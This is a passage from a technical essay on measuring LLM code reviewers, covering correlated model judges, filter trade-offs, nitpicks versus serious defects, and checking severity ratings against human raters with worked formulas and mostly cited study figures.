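With a correlation of 0.7 between judges, four extra judges add less than a percentage point of accuracy, and even a unanimous verdict is wrong more than one time in eight. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models on LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because the model did worse than a coin flip, independent votes should have lowered the accuracy of a five-vote majority to about 43%, but the votes were so similar that accuracy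 hardly changed.

The formula with ρ predicted jury accuracy to within 0.02 in every case, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 0.08 or 0.09. Some of that fit is automatic, because Yang and colleagues estimated ρ from the same votes. They also studied preferences between chat answers, so the correlation could differ for code findings. The OpenSSL case suggests it can be high there too.

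Using different models helps somewhat. In Agarwal's work on libfuse, a file-system library, agents from one model family approved 19 fixes, and a model from another family found errors in 3 of them. But Yang and colleagues found that mixed juries also did worse than they would if their members' errors were independent. Changing only the prompt may not help at all. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues averaged the scores from HalluJudge's four prompts with Gemini 3 and got an F1 of 0.81, lower than the best prompt alone.

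After two or three reviewers agree, more money is probably better spent on a test than on another reviewer. A test can also be wrong, but usually for different reasons than the reviewers.

### What a filter gains and loses

A filter is any step that discards findings before a person sees them, such as a grounding check or a model told to refute each finding. If a reviewer returns 100 findings and 30 are real, its precision is 30%. A filter that keeps 90% of the real findings and 10% of the false ones would leave 27 real and 7 false, raising precision to 79% (27 out of 34). Recall would fall by a tenth, for example from 50% of all defects to 45%.

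In general, if p is the precision before filtering, k the share of real findings that the filter keeps and m the share of false ones it keeps, the new precision is

p × k / (p × k + (1 − p) × m).

The ratio of the share of real findings a filter keeps to the share of false ones it keeps matters most. A filter that keeps 90% of the real findings and 50% of the false ones would raise precision from 30% to only 44%.

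Du and colleagues report real figures for a filter at Tencent. The company's static analysis tool, which scans code for possible faults without running it, had raised 433 warnings about three types of bug. Reviewers spent 10 to 20 minutes on each warning and found 328 of them (76%) to be false. With a basic prompt, four language models judged only 40% to 55% of the warnings correctly, compared with the 76% they would have got right by dismissing them all.

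The best method, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to find which conditions must hold for the program to reach the fault. A model then judges whether those conditions can all hold at once. The method's accuracy was 0.93 or 0.94 with each of the four models, and it removed 94% to 98% of the false warnings. But it kept only 75% to 88% of the real bugs, and the company expects at least 90%. Du and colleagues conclude that the method could replace one of the two rounds of human review, but not both.

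Claude Opus 4 kept the most real bugs, with k = 0.88 and m = 0.06. The formula gives a precision of 82%, up from 24% before the filter, and Du and colleagues measured 83%. The gain would be smaller in everyday use. Du and colleagues left out many false warnings because part of the code was missing, and they put the true share of false warnings above 90%. If only one warning in ten is real, the same filter gives a precision of 62%.

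A filter can also improve precision by rejecting almost everything. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer at Meta that looks for problems such as duplicated logic. One model collects issues, a second scores them, and handwritten rules remove more. The scoring and rules raised precision from 13.5% to 78.2%, but recall fell from 9.25% to 1.2%, which means they discarded about 87% of the real issues the first model had found. By the published rates, only two or three real findings remained per test run, so the 78% precision is based on very little data.

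The scoring model alone wasn't very good at telling valid issues from invalid ones. It was right 62% of the time on 200 reviews, half with a thumbs-up from developers and half with a thumbs-down. Much of the system's precision probably came from the handwritten rules and a strict cutoff. Wong and colleagues chose precision because their developers cared more about valid comments than complete ones. That is reasonable when people also review the code, but if no one does, most of the problems that the first model found would go unreported.

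### When the label is a matter of judgment

Some findings can't be checked by running code, so their labels depend on who assigns them. People can agree fairly well if the question is narrow. The two people who labeled the Atlassian comments decided only whether the diff supported each claim. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.78 in the first round and 0.84 in the third, after they had discussed their differences. Agreement between model judges may also depend on the type of comment. The two judges that Kumar compared agreed on 85% of the comments from a setup that produced many fabrications, and on 73% of the more specific comments from a setup that showed the reviewer whole files. With about 40 comments in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

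Test sets often leave out the comments that are hardest to label. *CRJudgeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can recognize invalid review comments, excluded those that people couldn't assess reliably from the available material. This left 764 technically correct comments and 65 incorrect ones, so a judge that called every comment correct would be 92% accurate. Du and colleagues discarded unresolved warnings, and Wong and colleagues kept only issues on which two engineers agreed. Any method will probably do worse on ordinary findings than on sets like these.

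A team that adjudicates its own reviewer's findings can avoid this by counting the undecided ones. Suppose 40 of 100 findings are confirmed, 10 are real but unimportant, 35 are refuted and 15 are undecided. If unimportant findings count as real, dropping the undecided ones gives a precision of 50 out of 85, or 59%. Keeping them gives a range from 50% to 65%, depending on how many are real. If two versions of a reviewer differ in precision by less than the width of that range, the team should settle more of the undecided findings before choosing between them.

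## Telling whether minor remarks crowd out serious defects

A nitpick passes the checks described so far because it is true. Reviewers can report mostly trifles without this causing them to miss serious defects, though the usual complaint about nitpicks combines the two claims. The reviewer of `total_sales`, for example, made two nitpicks and still found the bug on line 7.

### How much of a review is minor

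Most comments in human reviews aren't about bugs either. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a study of how people review instruction files for coding agents, cites classic research that put maintainability concerns, such as readability, naming and structure, at about 75% of review comments. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026) had a model label 176,613 human review comments. It labeled 80% as refactoring and 19% as bug fixes, and a comment could have more than one label.

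A maintainability remark isn't necessarily a nitpick, though. Advice to split up a tangled function may save more time than fixing a rare bug.

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counted the kinds of comments model reviewers make. The reviewers saw 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, each as it stood before the first human review. Half of the pull requests needed changes. A model labeled every comment as functional (about what the program does) or evolutionary (about how easy the code will be to maintain). The table gives averages over three models from 2025.

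| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Functional comments | Functional share | Known functional problems found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 2.09 | 0.39 | 19% | 25.0% |
| Two agents that debate, one for formatting and one for function | 2.75 | 0.54 | 20% | 26.3% |
| Plain prompt plus static-analysis warnings | 6.41 | 0.95 | 15% | 30.7% |
| PR-Review, a tool with a more elaborate prompt | 1.49 | 0.86 | 58% | 43.9% |

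With a plain prompt, about four in five comments had nothing to do with the program's behavior, which is close to the share for human reviewers. With PR-Review, most comments were functional. Only 14% of its output was about naming, documentation and layout, and another 25% suggested a different way to write code that already worked. So the first claim is true of only some reviewers, even among those that use the same models. What the model is asked also matters, as Jin and Chen's models rarely complained about style when they had to justify rejecting correct code.

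Categories like these are a poor substitute for counting nitpicks directly. A team can ask a developer who knows the code, but not which version of the reviewer is under test, whether each confirmed finding should be fixed now, later or never, and count the "never" findings as nitpicks. The team should report the number of nitpicks per code change as well as their share of all comments, because false alarms lower the share while making the review worse. For example, if four of a reviewer's eight comments are nitpicks, the share is 50%, and adding eight false alarms lowers it to 25%.

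### Which defects reviewers miss

*From Static to Dynamic* has the most direct evidence on severity. Its benchmark, MCR-Bench, assigns each defect one of six severity levels. For each level, the hit rate is the share of defects that a model reported.

| Severity | Meaning | Share of defects | Average hit rate, seven models | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Cosmetic only | 22.3% | 40.5% | 49.4% | 21.5% |
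| Minor | Small loss of function, or an easy workaround | 24.5% | 40.4% | 50.7% | 24.6% |
| Normal | Partial loss of function in specific conditions | 29.7% | 45.1% | 53.3% | 35.2% |
| Major | Major loss of function | 20.2% | 51.6% | 59.6% | 42.3% |
| Blocker | Stops development, testing or merging | 2.3% | 42.2% | 44.5% | 34.4% |
| Critical | Crash, data loss or severe memory leak | 0.9% | 52.3% | 66.7% | 38.0% |

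On average, the models found major defects more often than trivial ones, the opposite of what we would expect if minor remarks crowded out serious defects. The researchers read a sample of cases and concluded that serious defects affect behavior more and leave clearer signs in the code, the discussion and later revisions, while minor ones often depend on subtle conventions.

That explanation's mention of discussion is a reason for caution, because MCR-Bench covers pull requests with several rounds of review and the models could read the comments from earlier rounds. If people write more about serious defects, part of the higher hit rate may come from reading those comments. The defects also come from human reviews, so the benchmark can't show how well models find serious defects that the reviewers missed.

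Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Max found major defects about 20 points more often than trivial ones. For the other five models, the gap was 2 to 10 points. Blockers are an exception, with a hit rate close to that of trivial defects. The critical row covers only about 50 defects, so a single model's rate there has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern when the input included no human discussion. PR-Review found 55% of the known logic problems, 13% of the known naming and comment problems, and 4% of the known layout problems. They suspect this is because people disagree about which stylistic changes are necessary, so a model has little chance of guessing what a particular reviewer asked for. That explanation seems at least as likely as minor defects being hard to spot.

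The exception in their data is "larger defects", a category that resembles the blockers. PR-Review found only 19% of these. The category covers pull requests that the projects never merged, typically because they lacked features or needed fundamental rethinking. Reviewers seem fairly good at noticing a faulty line but much worse at noticing that the whole change is inadequate.

### Whether the trifles cause the misses

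Reviewers still miss about half of the major defects in MCR-Bench, and trifles could be part of the reason if a review has limited room. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that it does. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PR-Review had a recall of 38% on pull requests with one known problem and 12% on those with four. Its precision was about 30% in both cases. Multiplying the number of known problems by recall and dividing by precision gives roughly the number of comments per pull request:

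1 × 0.384 / 0.302 ≈ 1.3 and 4 × 0.118 / 0.296 ≈ 1.6.

The reviewers made hardly any more comments when there were four times as many problems. In a review with one or two comments, a remark about a variable name could easily take the place of a comment about a bug.

But the reviewer that received static-analysis warnings made three times as many comments as the plain prompt and didn't find fewer functional problems. Its average recall was higher, though almost all of the gain came from one of the three models, DeepSeek-R1. The extra comments may still have distracted readers from the bugs it found, since a developer would have had to read more than six comments per pull request, nearly all of them false alarms by the benchmark's count.

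None of these studies isolated the effect, but doing so would be easy. A tester could take artifacts with a known serious defect and make a second copy of each, leaving the defect unchanged but adding several harmless blemishes, such as inconsistent spacing, a vague name and a missing comment. If the reviewer finds the defect less often in the untidy copies, minor remarks are crowding out serious defects.

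A reviewer can miss defects even when its comments aren't trivial. In *From Static to Dynamic*, GPT-5.2 found 56% of the known defects with a plain prompt and 34% when it ran inside a review tool called PR-Agent. The tool's comments still had a higher average quality score (0.88 against 0.72) because they were much more informative, though they scored slightly lower for relevance and clarity. PR-Agent was designed for a single round of review, which may explain some of the lower detection rate. Gemini Code Assist also detected few of the known defects, although its comments were mostly useful.

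In other cases the reviewer finds the defect and approves the change anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* reports that Claude Haiku, at high effort, accepted 28 wrong patches and named the defect in 16 of those reviews. Removing nitpicks wouldn't necessarily have changed those verdicts.

### Why trifles are easy to produce

A reviewer can usually make a nitpick from the diff alone. Line 9 of `total_sales` shows that `total += amount` would be shorter, regardless of where the sales come from or what calls the function. But a claim about behavior often depends on code elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues examined 100 false alarms about functionality and attributed 48 to a poor understanding of context. In one, the reviewer warned that unpacking a variable could crash the program, although the same commit had already made that variable a tuple, which is safe to unpack.

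Nitpicks are also seldom false, so they can make a reviewer look more accurate. Suppose a reviewer reports ten bugs and four are real, a precision of 40%. If it adds ten true remarks about naming, and the tester counts every true comment as correct, precision rises to 14 out of 20, or 70%, although the reviewer has found no more bugs.

The effect disappears when the tester counts only comments that match a list of known problems. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, which uses such a list, PR-Review's precision was about the same for names and comments (16%) as for logic (17%). Recall on serious defects is a safer measure, since nitpicks can't raise it.

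### What Ericsson and Meta did about noise

The telecommunications company Ericsson built a code reviewer on small open models, mainly from the Llama 2 generation. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that told the model to comment only on significant concerns and to say nothing about satisfactory code. Nine experienced developers used the tool for fifteen days. When asked about the shortcomings of unsatisfactory reviews, four said the review sometimes only explained the code, three said it focused on irrelevant areas, and two said it was factually wrong. Four of the nine said the tool saved them time.

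The survey had only nine respondents, but irrelevance wasn't their main complaint. In an earlier round, experts praised suggestions for more meaningful variable names, which other developers might call nitpicks. The model also found all the bugs that Ramesh and colleagues planted in 15 code snippets, though they describe these bugs as relatively easy to catch. They didn't compare the restrained prompt with an unrestrained one, so we don't know how many defects, if any, the restraint causes the model to miss.

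Wong and colleagues describe a language-model reviewer at Meta that looks mainly for maintainability issues, so their work can't show whether those issues crowd out bugs. It does show how hard it is to tell a useful remark about maintainability from a nitpick. In one of their examples of nitpicking, the model correctly noted that a simple three-line fetch resembled code elsewhere and suggested moving it into a shared function.

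They tried to suppress such remarks at several points. They used one model to remove nitpicking comments from the human reviews used for training, and a second to score each finding from 0 to 10, with 8 to 10 reserved for major bugs and security concerns. They instructed the second model to reject complaints about documentation if any documentation already existed. Developers complained most about findings on documentation, unnamed constants and duplicated logic. Training the scoring model on developers' feedback lowered its average score for these types by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, while scores within each type typically varied by about 2 points.

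More than 5,000 engineers have access to the system, and about 60% of their votes on its comments are positive. Those votes don't cover the comments that the system's filters discard, which include most of the real issues its first model finds.

### Three remedies and how to check their cost

The simplest remedy is to leave style to deterministic tools. A formatter fixes layout, and a linter (a program that checks code against fixed rules) finds many naming and structure problems the same way every time. The team then tells the reviewer to skip whatever these tools cover. Giving the reviewer the linter's output instead produced the lowest precision of any method in Zeng and colleagues' test, 2.8%.

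The risk is that a serious defect can look like a style problem. A reviewer might remark that the name `last_day` is misleading because the loop leaves that day out. The remark is about naming, but it leads the reader to the defect on line 7. To check whether the change loses such remarks, a team can take the serious defects its reviewer caught before the change, pick out those it reported as naming, documentation or structure issues, and see whether it still reports them.

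Another remedy is to review behavior and maintainability in separate passes, so that the two kinds of comment don't compete for space. Zeng and colleagues' closest test of this used a pair of debating agents, which found about as many functional problems as the plain prompt and raised more false alarms. But those agents had to agree on one report, so two independent passes with separate lists might do better.

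A fair test compares two specialized passes with two identical general passes, because a second attempt finds more problems whatever its instructions. When Zeng and colleagues merged ten ordinary reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, recall rose from 14% to 30%. If specialized passes don't find more than the same number of general ones, separating the tasks isn't helping.

The remaining remedy is to limit the number of comments, which depends on the reviewer ranking them well. A limit of three on `total_sales`, ordered by the reviewer's own severity ratings, would drop both nitpicks and keep comments 1, 2 and 3, which are the real defect and two hallucinated objections. But if the reviewer had described the bug only in comment 6, which it rated minor, the limit could have removed the only report of it.

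If software caps the number of comments after the review, the team can easily count the serious defects the cap removed by reading the discarded comments. If the limit is in the prompt instead, such as "at most three comments", there is no discarded list, so the team has to run the reviewer on the same artifacts with and without the limit.

Suppose a team does this with 100 serious defects. The reviewer loses 9 that it used to catch and gains 3, so recall falls by 6 points. The margin of error for this paired comparison is

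1.96 × √(9 + 3 − (9 − 3)² / 100) / 100 ≈ 0.067,

or nearly 7 points, so the fall could be chance. With 400 defects and the same proportions, the margin would be about 3 points and the loss would be clear. Running each version several times also helps, because a single run is unreliable. Across five runs of the same model on Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, only 27 known problems turned up every time.

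A team with fewer defects can still learn from reading the nine losses. If the reviewer's new output never mentions a defect, the reviewer may have missed it by chance, and another run could find it. If a filter or cap removed a comment that reported the defect, the remedy caused the loss.

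## Checking and correcting severity ratings

A cap on the number of comments works only if the severity ratings are right, and those for `total_sales` were not.

Severity is the harm that a fault would do if it were real. It is easy to confuse with how sure the reviewer is that the fault exists, how soon the team should fix it, and how hard it is to fix. The bug on line 7 is severe because it leaves a day's sales out of the monthly report, even though fixing it takes one character. If nobody runs the report until the end of the month, the team may sensibly fix a milder fault in the checkout page first, which lowers the bug's priority but not its severity.

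### Why one score is not enough

The 0-to-10 scores that Wong and colleagues used at Meta mix several of these questions. During training, a judge model gave 0 to entirely incorrect issues and graded the rest from 1 to 10 on quality and correctness. In daily use, the score that decides whether developers see an issue covers both validity and relevance.

Suppose a single score for each issue is the chance that it is real multiplied by the harm it would do. A remark about a variable name that is certainly true but hardly matters might get 1.0 × 2 = 2. A suspected loss of customer data with a 20% chance of being real would get 0.2 × 10 = 2. The team should ignore the remark about the name and test for the data loss, but a threshold of 3 discards both. A combined score also makes changes over time hard to interpret. If the average rises after a new prompt, the reviewer may be inventing fewer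 faults or finding more serious ones.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports separately how many of a model's findings were real and how many were also rated correctly as severe. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, searched more than 1,000 open-source projects for security flaws and rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical. Security researchers, mostly at six outside firms, checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and at least high in severity. So 165 findings were false, and another 493, almost a third of the real flaws, were overrated, which the 90.6% precision figure does not show.

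A bug can be real and do almost no harm. Anthropic (2026) tracks these findings on a dashboard that counts a bug as a true positive even if the project's maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for instance because ordinary use never reaches the code.

### Comparing the reviewer's ratings with people's

To check the ratings, a team samples findings with each label and first removes the false ones, since a fault that doesn't exist has no severity. At least two people who know the product then rate the rest on the reviewer's scale, without seeing its ratings. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two PhD students in security labeled 50 findings without seeing the decisions of the model they were checking. They judged whether each finding matched a known flaw. Severity is more a matter of opinion, so seeing the model's rating would probably sway people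 more.

The figures in this table are invented. The reviewer labeled 20 real findings critical, 20 major and 20 minor, and people rated the same 60 for severity.

| Reviewer's label | People say critical | People say major | People say minor | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 7 | 5 | 40% |
| Major | 1 | 9 | 10 | 45% |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 17 | 85% |

Exact agreement is the share of findings on which the labels match, here 8 + 9 + 17 = 34 out of 60, or 57%.

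The mean signed error shows whether the reviewer's ratings are too high or too low on average. With minor counted as 1, major as 2 and critical as 3, the error for each finding is the reviewer's rating minus the people's rating. Of the 20 findings that the reviewer called critical, seven are one level too high and five are two levels too high, so the mean error is (7 + 10) / 20 = 0.85 levels. Over all 60 findings, it is 22 / 60, or 0.37 levels too high.

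Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement, like the ordinary kappa used earlier for labels, but it also treats a large disagreement as worse than a small one. The formula is

κ_w = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E).

The sums run over the nine cells of the table. O is the number of findings in a cell, E is the number expected by chance, and w is the square of the difference between the two labels. For the cell where the reviewer's label is critical and the human label is minor, O is 5, E is 20 × 32 / 60 = 10.7, and w is 2² = 4. The sums of wO and wE are 44 and 82, so κ_w = 1 − 44 / 82 = 0.46. Ben Sghaier and colleagues used this squared version to compare a model's 1-to-10 ratings of review comments with people's.

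A model's ratings can be biased even when their kappa is respectable. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026) compared a model's ratings of developers' prompts with people's ratings. On one scale the weighted kappa was 0.53, which counts as moderate agreement. Over 80 prompts, the mean absolute error was 0.475 and the mean signed error was −0.45, so 37 of the 38 total points of error came from the model rating too low. This bias is fairly easy to correct, but a team that looked only at kappa would miss it.

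The share of critical findings that people confirm is the most useful figure for anyone who acts on a label, but a reliable estimate needs a large enough sample. If people confirm 8 out of 20, the margin of error is about 21 points, so the true share could be from 19% to 61%. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 90 critical findings.

Overall figures also need reweighting, because the sample has equal numbers of each label and the reviewer's normal output probably doesn't. If 10% of its findings are critical, 30% major and 60% minor, exact agreement in normal use is 0.1 × 40% + 0.3 × 45% + 0.6 × 85%, or about 69%.

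Comparing a reviewer's severity ratings across repeated runs doesn't show whether they are correct. *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025) ran GPT-4o twice on the same websites and reports reasonable agreement between the two sets of severity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4. But a reviewer that always rated faults one level too high would show perfect agreement between runs. Repeated runs are still useful because they can reveal unstable ratings. The security company Tenable reports in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that the number of findings and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30% between runs.

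### When people rechecked Claude's ratings

Claude's severity ratings for security flaws held up less well in a later, larger check than in the first published one. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, contractors had reviewed 198 reports. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, their severity ratings agreed with Claude's in 89% of them, and Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that this was exact agreement. In the later check of 1,752 findings, exact agreement can't have been above 62.4%, because people confirmed only that share as high or critical. The early figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The early reports may have been unusually clear cases, or the contractors may have been confirming ratings they could see.

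The maintainers of the affected projects agreed with Claude's ratings less often. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high and maintainers rated 51.3% that way, so maintainers confirmed at most 56% of Claude's critical and high labels. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data. Maintainers may have reasons to play down faults in their software, though they also know best how people use it.

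Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports a smaller comparison in enough detail to calculate the error. Echo, a software supply-chain company, analyzed 27 flaws that had received public identifiers.

| | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos's ratings | 8 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Ratings after outside review | 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

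Mythos overrated 13 of the 27 flaws and underrated one, so exact agreement was 48%. On a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), its mean signed error was 15 / 27, or 0.56 levels too high. Only one of its eight critical ratings was correct.

All of these samples consist mostly of findings that the model had already rated high or critical. People can't rate a critical finding any higher, so a sample of critical findings can only reveal overrating. Some medium and low findings might have deserved a higher rating, and these figures would hardly show it. A team should therefore recheck some of its reviewer's minor findings too. In the invented table, people rated one minor finding critical, and that is probably the most serious error in the table.

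### Scoring flaws against a public standard

A sample that covers the whole severity range gives a fairer picture. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) uses a fixed formula to turn eight judgments about a security flaw into a score from 0 to 10. Four concern how hard the flaw is to exploit, such as whether an attacker needs a login. Three rate the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, scope, is whether the damage reaches something under a different security authority. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 to 10 are critical.

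Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, gave eight models 240 reports from Huntr, a site that rewards people for reporting flaws. For each report, the vendor and the person who reported the flaw had already agreed on eight severity judgments. The models, all old by now, ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and each was tested with up to four prompts. The best combinations of model and prompt chose the right level for 49.6% of the reports, compared with 39.2% for always answering "medium". Every combination rated at least 45% of the reports too severe, and the worst did so for 91%. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognized more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

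Overrating was common but not universal. One combination scored 47.9% of the reports too low, so it must have overrated and underrated about equally often. A team therefore can't assume that its own reviewer rates severity too high.

Higher accuracy figures exist, but for an easier task. Feng and colleagues cite an evaluation in which GPT-5 got about 79% of individual CVSS judgments right on more than 31,000 short public descriptions of flaws. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all eight judgments right for a flaw would be only about 15% (0.79⁸). Errors in the same report are probably correlated, which would make the real figure higher, but one wrong judgment can still change a flaw's severity level.

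The official scores are also imperfect. For four of the reports, Feng and colleagues compared Huntr's score with the one in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalog. The scores differed for three of the four, and for one flaw they were 8.1 and 3.5. Nobody knows how much of a model's 50% error rate is disagreement that human experts would also show. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a research review, found no controlled comparison with human analysts' decisions.

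There is even less evidence on ordinary review comments. The study closest to code review may be *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and Gourley, 2026), in which models predicted CVSS scores from snippets of C and C++ code. Its main result is that a small local model came close to the best cloud model, which doesn't establish that either is accurate enough to rank a team's bugs. Some code-review test sets label severity, but the labels in *CR-Bench-v2* come from Claude, so matching them would only show agreement with Claude.

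In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, many approvals of wrong patches included a functional concern, which is some indirect evidence that code reviewers underrate severity. A model may tend to exaggerate security flaws when it is searching for them, and to excuse the problems it finds when it is deciding whether to approve a change. That is a guess, but it is a good reason not to apply a correction from security research to a code reviewer.

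### Why ratings go wrong

The harm a fault does depends on where and how people use the software, and the code usually doesn't contain that information. Mythos gave a critical rating to a flaw in Temporal Server, which runs multi-step jobs for other programs. The maintainers scored it 2.3, because an attacker would need to already have a privileged internal credential and could affect only jobs they knew about. Mythos also rated a flaw in the storage server MinIO as critical, but the attack requires the cluster's root credential and gives only read access, so MinIO settled on medium.

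Public CVSS scores deliberately leave out deployment. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) explains that the standard has separate "environmental" metrics for a particular user's situation, but that public assessments use only the base metrics. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) adds that base scores often reflect the worst case, and that a vendor's version may deserve a different score depending on how the vendor compiles and ships it. A model that has learned from public scores may therefore have learned to ignore deployment details that a team needs to know.

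Models also tend to reason toward the worst case. In one of the Huntr reports, an attacker could overwrite files and, the reporter added, use this to plant login keys. The agreed score gave no points for disclosure of confidential data, because the flaw disclosed none. Every model that returned a usable rating gave confidentiality the highest level, and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning went from overwriting files to running code to reading data. When information was missing, the models often noted the gap and then chose a higher score. Feng and colleagues point out that one plausible attack is enough for a high rating, while a low rating needs some assurance that nothing worse is possible, which reports rarely give.

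How far a rating should follow such a chain depends partly on how severity is defined. Another report showed that a user could change an account's email address without entering a password. Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter hadn't claimed. Feng and colleagues treat this as an error, but Huntr's score of 8.1 assumes the takeover, and if an attacker could carry it out, it should count as part of the harm. It is useful to check whether the code supports each step in the chain.

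An example in the prompt could also skew severity ratings, so that a reviewer shown only a critical bug rates too many findings as critical. The evidence for this is weak. Adding one scored report to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about four points and raised Llama 3.1 405B's by about as much. A team can test its own prompt by having the reviewer rate the same findings twice, once with a minor example and once with a critical one, and comparing the average ratings.

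### Writing down what each level means

The obvious remedy is to define each label by its consequences and give an example. For its Claude Security product, Anthropic defines medium as limited impact with one realistic precondition, such as a login, and gives the example of a database attack behind a login that exposes a few harmless fields. Low requires special conditions that the attacker doesn't control as well. For a shop's reporting code, the scale might look like this:

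| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Ordinary use gives a wrong result or loses data, and nobody would notice | The monthly total leaves out the last day |
| Major | A crash or wrong result under conditions that sometimes occur | A sale without a day stops the report, and such sales exist |
| Minor | No effect on results | Line 9 could be shorter |

On this scale, comment 6 about totals that "may come out a little low" is critical, whatever its tone.

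Written criteria probably help most when they are split into separate questions. The review of vulnerability studies reports better agreement when models answer the CVSS questions one by one than when they give a single number. For a code reviewer, the questions could be who triggers the fault, how often, what they lose and whether they would notice. Ordinary software can then turn the answers into a label, which also avoids arithmetic mistakes by the model. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B both gave 9.8 for a set of answers that the CVSS formula scores as 10.0.

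Severity criteria alone won't stop a model from speculating. Claude Opus 5.5 had access to the CVSS specification and a Python interpreter when it inferred the account takeover.

### Asking for a concrete failure

A team can also require a failure scenario with each rating, stating who does what, under which conditions, and what goes wrong. The scenario for line 7 could be: "At the end of the month the manager runs the report for days 1 to 30, and the sales from day 30 are missing." Writing a scenario can lead a reviewer to raise a rating as well as lower it. For example, a reviewer that had to write one for comment 6 would have trouble calling the problem minor.

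Feng and colleagues tried something similar on four reports. A model rewrote each report into fields that separated the attacker's abilities and the observed effects from the reporter's claims, and listed what the report left unknown. With the rewritten reports, Opus 5.5's scores fell from 9.1 to 7.5, from 9.8 to 7.8 and, for the email flaw, from 6.1 to 4.2. The lower scores weren't necessarily more accurate, and the ratings looked worse than before when compared with Huntr's scores.

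The wording of the rewritten report also affected scores. When an earlier version stated that the reporter did not claim a takeover, the email flaw's score dropped to 2.4. A demand for evidence can also make a model stop too early. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored the file-overwriting flaw at only 4.0 because the demonstration had created a file without overwriting one. A scenario should therefore describe what the flaw would do in realistic use, which may be much more than a small demonstration did.

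The reviewer also needs the option to answer "undetermined". When the prompt allowed this, both Claude models used it where a fact was missing, such as whether a library function can receive input over a network. A person who knows the deployment can often supply that fact in a minute.

### Having a second model rate the findings again

In the code-review system Cloudflare described in April 2026, up to seven specialist agents read a change, covering areas such as security, performance, documentation and compliance with the company's engineering rules. A coordinator collects their findings, removes duplicates, judges how severe the issues actually are, and posts a single comment. Its severity judgments matter because the system can block a merge over serious problems.

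A good argument for this arrangement is that a documentation specialist sees only documentation faults, so it may rate its worst finding as critical. A coordinator that sees all the findings can compare a missing paragraph with a possible data leak. But if it relies on the specialists' descriptions, it may repeat their exaggerations, and like them it will lack knowledge of the deployment.

In *From Description to Score* (2025), models misclassified many of the same vulnerabilities, and combining them helped only marginally. Tone can also distort judgments. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better and return probabilities instead of text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Ordinary language models from 2026 were less biased.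 The study did not test severity ratings, but an alarmed description of a fault might have a similar effect on them.

It is therefore safer to give the second model the code, the failure scenario and the written scale, but not the original rating. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, a false note from an earlier reviewer overturned many correct verdicts, and an earlier rating could have the same effect. To find out whether the second rating is worthwhile, the team can compare both sets of ratings with people's ratings of the same sample. The review has got worse if the second model downgrades several truly critical findings to minor, even if the average signed error moves closer to zero.

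### Correcting from past ratings

Once people have rated a sample, the team can correct future labels without changing the reviewer. In the invented example, the reviewer rated its 20 critical findings 0.85 levels too high on average. Relabeling all of them as major brings the mean error to −0.15, but exact agreement on them falls from 8 to 7 and no critical findings are left. The correction removes most of the average error but doesn't identify the 8 findings that people also rated critical.

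It is usually better to keep the severity label and show how often people have confirmed it, for example "critical: people confirmed 8 of the last 20". A developer then knows to check the finding before setting aside other work, and the findings still reach somebody who can tell which ones are critical.

Corrections may need to differ by type of finding. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, studied a related problem, whether a model's confidence in its code changes matches how often they are correct. They got better estimates by grouping similar cases and fitting a curve to each group than by the usual method of fitting one curve to all past results. A reviewer might overrate security findings and underrate wrong totals, and a single correction would make one of them worse. But every group needs its own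 human ratings, and with 20 per group the uncertainty would be larger than most differences between groups. Two or three broad groups are probably the most that a small team can support.

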